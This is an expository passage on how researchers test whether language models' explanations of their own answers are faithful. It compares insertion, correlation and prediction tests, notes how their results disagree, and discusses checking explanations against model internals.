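Asking a model to explain a decision may change the decision. An experimenter can measure this effect by asking the same questions with and without the request for an explanation and comparing the decisions. The experimenter can also prevent the effect by getting the decision first and requesting the explanation in a later message. Siegel and colleagues tested models with the decision first and with the explanation first. An explanation that comes first may help produce the decision, as with reasoning written before an answer. An explanation that comes second can still describe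 the reasons accurately, but the model has to reconstruct them.

### A mention is not an attribution

A model can mention a word without presenting it as a reason. If an explanation said the building's greyish color was irrelevant, the insertion test would still credit the model with mentioning it, even though the color had changed its answer. *The Probabilities Also Matter* (2024), which introduced the correlation test, acknowledges that an illogical explanation would pass if it included the right words. The opposite error is also possible, because an explanation that used "gray" instead of "greyish" would count as leaving the color out.

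Matton and colleagues reduce this problem by having a language model judge whether an explanation presents a concept as an influence on the answer. The judge can make mistakes, but it can recognize a synonym or a denial. Prediction tests go further, because someone who read that the color was irrelevant would wrongly predict that changing it makes no difference.

### Measures that disagree

The older insertion test and the original correlation test use the same insertions and explanations, but Siegel and colleagues found that scores on one accounted for only 9% of the variation in scores on the other. Studies also disagree about whether larger models explain themselves better. Siegel and colleagues found that they do, but *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* found this trend in the Qwen models and not in the commercial ones. Matton and colleagues got their highest scores from GPT-3.5, the weakest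 model they tested.

Some of this disagreement is harmless because the tests measure different things. A model might be good at mentioning an odd word in a sentence but bad at mentioning that a job candidate's gender affected its answer. The disagreement becomes a problem when someone reports a single score as the model's faithfulness. A developer who tried several tests could report only the one with the best score.

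*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* includes a framework for checking how reliably existing measures evaluate written reasoning. The most convincing check would use a model whose reasons are already known. For example, researchers could train a model to approve loans based on income alone, then write one set of explanations citing income and another citing employment history. A good measure should score the first set higher, even if people find the second more convincing.

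### Predicting behavior does not reveal the mechanism

Even a perfect score on these tests would not show how the model reached its answer. In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, explanations swapped in from other models closed 88% to 95% as much of the gap as the models' own explanations did. The other models couldn't observe the original model's reasoning, so most of the benefit came from something an outsider can work out from the question and the answer, such as which symptoms usually matter for heart disease.

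Nussbaum-Hoffer and colleagues try to describe the reasoning itself with a causal graph that runs from the text, through concepts such as "headache" and "sensitivity to light", to the model's diagnosis. But they assume that the text affects the diagnosis only through those concepts. If the model also reacted to the patient's spelling, the graph would have no arrow for that effect, though it could still predict the model's answers well.

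Predicting a model's behavior is enough for many purposes. A doctor who knows that a model will change its diagnosis if the patient is older can allow for that without knowing which layer represents age. But prediction is less reliable in unusual cases, and it doesn't show a developer what to change inside the network. Where prediction isn't enough, researchers can test the model's explanation as a hypothesis. If the model attributes its diagnosis to the timing of a rash, they can look for the part of the network that represents the timing, replace its state with the state produced by another patient's notes, and check whether the diagnosis changes as the explanation implies.
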